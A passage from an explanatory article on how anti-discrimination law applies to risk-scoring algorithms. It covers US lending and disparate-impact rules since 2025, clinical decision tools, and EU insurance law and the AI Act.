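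The distinction between weighting a factor differently by race and adding points for race is difficult to maintain. Suppose the risk is 20 percent for everyone with stable housing, and that unstable housing raises it to 30 percent for white defendants only. Among defendants with unstable housing, a white defendant then gets a score of 30 percent and a black defendant gets 20 percent. The same algorithm can be described as giving housing a different weight by race, or as adding ten points for being white among people with unstable housing. For these defendants, race affects the score fairly directly. Hellman's argument also doesn't cover a score that simply adds points for race.

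She warns that the Supreme Court has not ruled on either of her examples. The Court has since become less receptive to arguments like hers. In 2023 it struck down race-conscious admissions at Harvard and the University of North Carolina, writing that universities may never use race as a "stereotype or negative". A score that raises someone's estimated risk because of their race would be hard to reconcile with that ruling.

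Scholars also disagree about whether developers may change a score because of its effects on different races. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the city of New Haven threw out the results of a promotion test for firefighters because very few minority candidates had qualified. The Supreme Court held that this was disparate treatment of those who had passed, since the city lacked strong evidence that using the results would have made it liable for disparate impact. Some conclude from this that a developer may not correct an algorithm after seeing its racial effects. Hellman thinks they read too much into the case, because the firefighters had spent time and money preparing and were about to lose something they had earned, whereas nobody has yet relied on a score that a developer changes before using it.

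### Disparate impact since April 2025

If a lender can't use race, a rule against disparate impact gives it a reason to check how its race-blind score affects different racial groups. The Supreme Court recognised disparate impact claims under Title VII in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971) and under the Fair Housing Act in 2015. A neutral practice could violate these laws even if nobody intended to discriminate, so a disparate impact claim is the natural way to challenge unintentional redlining.

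On 23 April 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which made it federal policy to "eliminate the use of disparate-impact liability in all contexts" as far as possible. The order told agencies to "deprioritize enforcement" of rules that include such liability, according to the ABA Banking Journal (2026). In December 2025, the Department of Justice removed disparate impact from its civil rights rules for organisations it funds.

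On 22 April 2026, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) published a final rule that removes the "effects test" from Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. The test had been in the regulation since 1977 and made lenders liable for disparate impact. The CFPB argues that the act lacks the language about effects that led the Supreme Court to allow disparate-impact claims under other laws. The test was originally based on the act's legislative history, including a 1976 Senate report, according to which courts were free to consider the effects of a lender's practices.

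The National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group, objects in *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections Regulation B* that the new reading contradicts 50 years of consistent authority from Congress, courts and regulators. The law firm Greenberg Traurig notes in *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026) that the rule took effect on 21 July 2026 and that courts may not agree with it. The Supreme Court has never decided whether the act covers disparate impact. Since a 2024 ruling, federal judges have not had to defer to an agency's reading of an unclear law, so the CFPB's view won't settle the matter.

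The same rule restricts one of the few lawful ways to use race in lending. Special purpose credit programmes let lenders offer loans to a class of people who would otherwise be unlikely to get them or would get worse terms. Members of that class could share a protected characteristic, but according to the CFPB's summary, *12 CFR Part 1002*, lenders may no longer use race, colour, national origin or sex to define the class.

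In late 2026, federal law bars a US lender from adding race or sex to its score to correct a known error, and the lender's main consumer regulator no longer regards the unequal effects of a score that omits them as a violation. Deliberate discrimination through proxies remains illegal. An executive order can't repeal a statute, so workers can still sue over disparate impact under Title VII, which has expressly allowed such claims since 1991. Mortgage applicants can still bring disparate-impact claims under the Supreme Court's reading of the Fair Housing Act. But applicants for credit cards or personal loans have a much weaker claim than before.

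### Rules on clinical tools

Health care has not had an equally strict ban on using race as an input. Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act forbids discrimination in health programmes that receive federal money. In 2024, the US Department of Health and Human Services issued a rule applying this prohibition to "patient care decision support tools", which range from paper flowcharts to AI.

From May 2025, the rule required hospitals and other providers to make reasonable efforts both to identify which of their tools use race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability as an input and to reduce the risk of discrimination from each of those tools. The rule did not ban such inputs, so a hospital could keep a cancer model that used race if it had good evidence that the model helped patients.

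The duty to search for tools applies to those that use a protected attribute as an input. A hospital could therefore comply fully and still overlook a race-blind score that underestimates black women's risk of advanced breast cancer. The general ban on discrimination through clinical tools still covers that score, but somebody would have to test its calibration by race to find the error.

### Insurance and the AI Act in Europe

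European law reached much the same conclusion about insurance as *Manhart* did about pensions. A 2004 directive on equal treatment of men and women in goods and services banned the use of sex in calculating premiums. But Article 5(2) let countries make an exception where accurate statistics showed that sex was a determining factor in the risk. The Belgian consumer association Test-Achats challenged Belgium's use of this exception.

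On 1 March 2011, in case C-236/09, the Court of Justice of the European Union struck down Article 5(2) with effect from 21 December 2012. The court didn't dispute the statistics. It reasoned that the directive treated men and women as being in comparable situations, and that an exception without a time limit would defeat the directive's aim of equal treatment. Advocate General Juliane Kokott, who advised the court, had gone further, arguing that sex merely stands in for habits and circumstances that are harder to measure, and that convenience doesn't justify using it.

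The ruling helps whichever sex is riskier to insure. Young men benefit because car insurers can't charge them more than young women. Women benefit when they buy annuities, because insurers can't use their longer average lifespan to offer them a lower yearly income. Pricing accurately by sex would reverse both effects, so it isn't obvious that the ban is better for women overall.

The Racial Equality Directive of 2000 forbids direct discrimination in employment and in access to goods and services, with narrow exceptions. A neutral practice that disadvantages an ethnic group is lawful if it is an appropriate and necessary way to pursue a legitimate aim. A bank can therefore try to justify a score that ignores ethnicity but has unequal effects, but it has little chance of justifying one that uses ethnicity against an applicant.

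The EU's AI Act of 2024 adds rules for the systems themselves. It classes AI that assesses creditworthiness, or prices life and health insurance, as high-risk. It also bans AI that predicts whether someone will commit a crime based solely on profiling or personality traits, which comes close to creating a legal right to individual treatment. The ban does not cover tools that support a human assessment based on objective facts about a person's involvement in crime.

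Testing a high-risk system for calibration by ethnicity requires data on ethnicity, which EU privacy law strictly limits. Article 10(5) of the EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, let providers use such sensitive data when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They had to show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, wouldn't work. They also had to restrict and record access, keep the data from other parties, and delete it once they had corrected the bias. Sex and age aren't on the list of specially protected data, so testing by those attributes is less restricted.

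In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending the act, partly to let providers and users of other AI systems process sensitive data for the same purpose. The amended act, in force since July 2026, postpones the duties for high-risk systems until December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring and until August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

Permission to use ethnicity data to look for bias does not extend to scoring people by ethnicity. A score that uses ethnicity requires that information for every new applicant, which is hard to reconcile with a duty to delete the data after correcting the bias. For example, a bank could use the data to discover that its score understates the risk of one ethnic group and overstates that of another. It would then have to find a correction that still works without knowing applicants' ethnicity.
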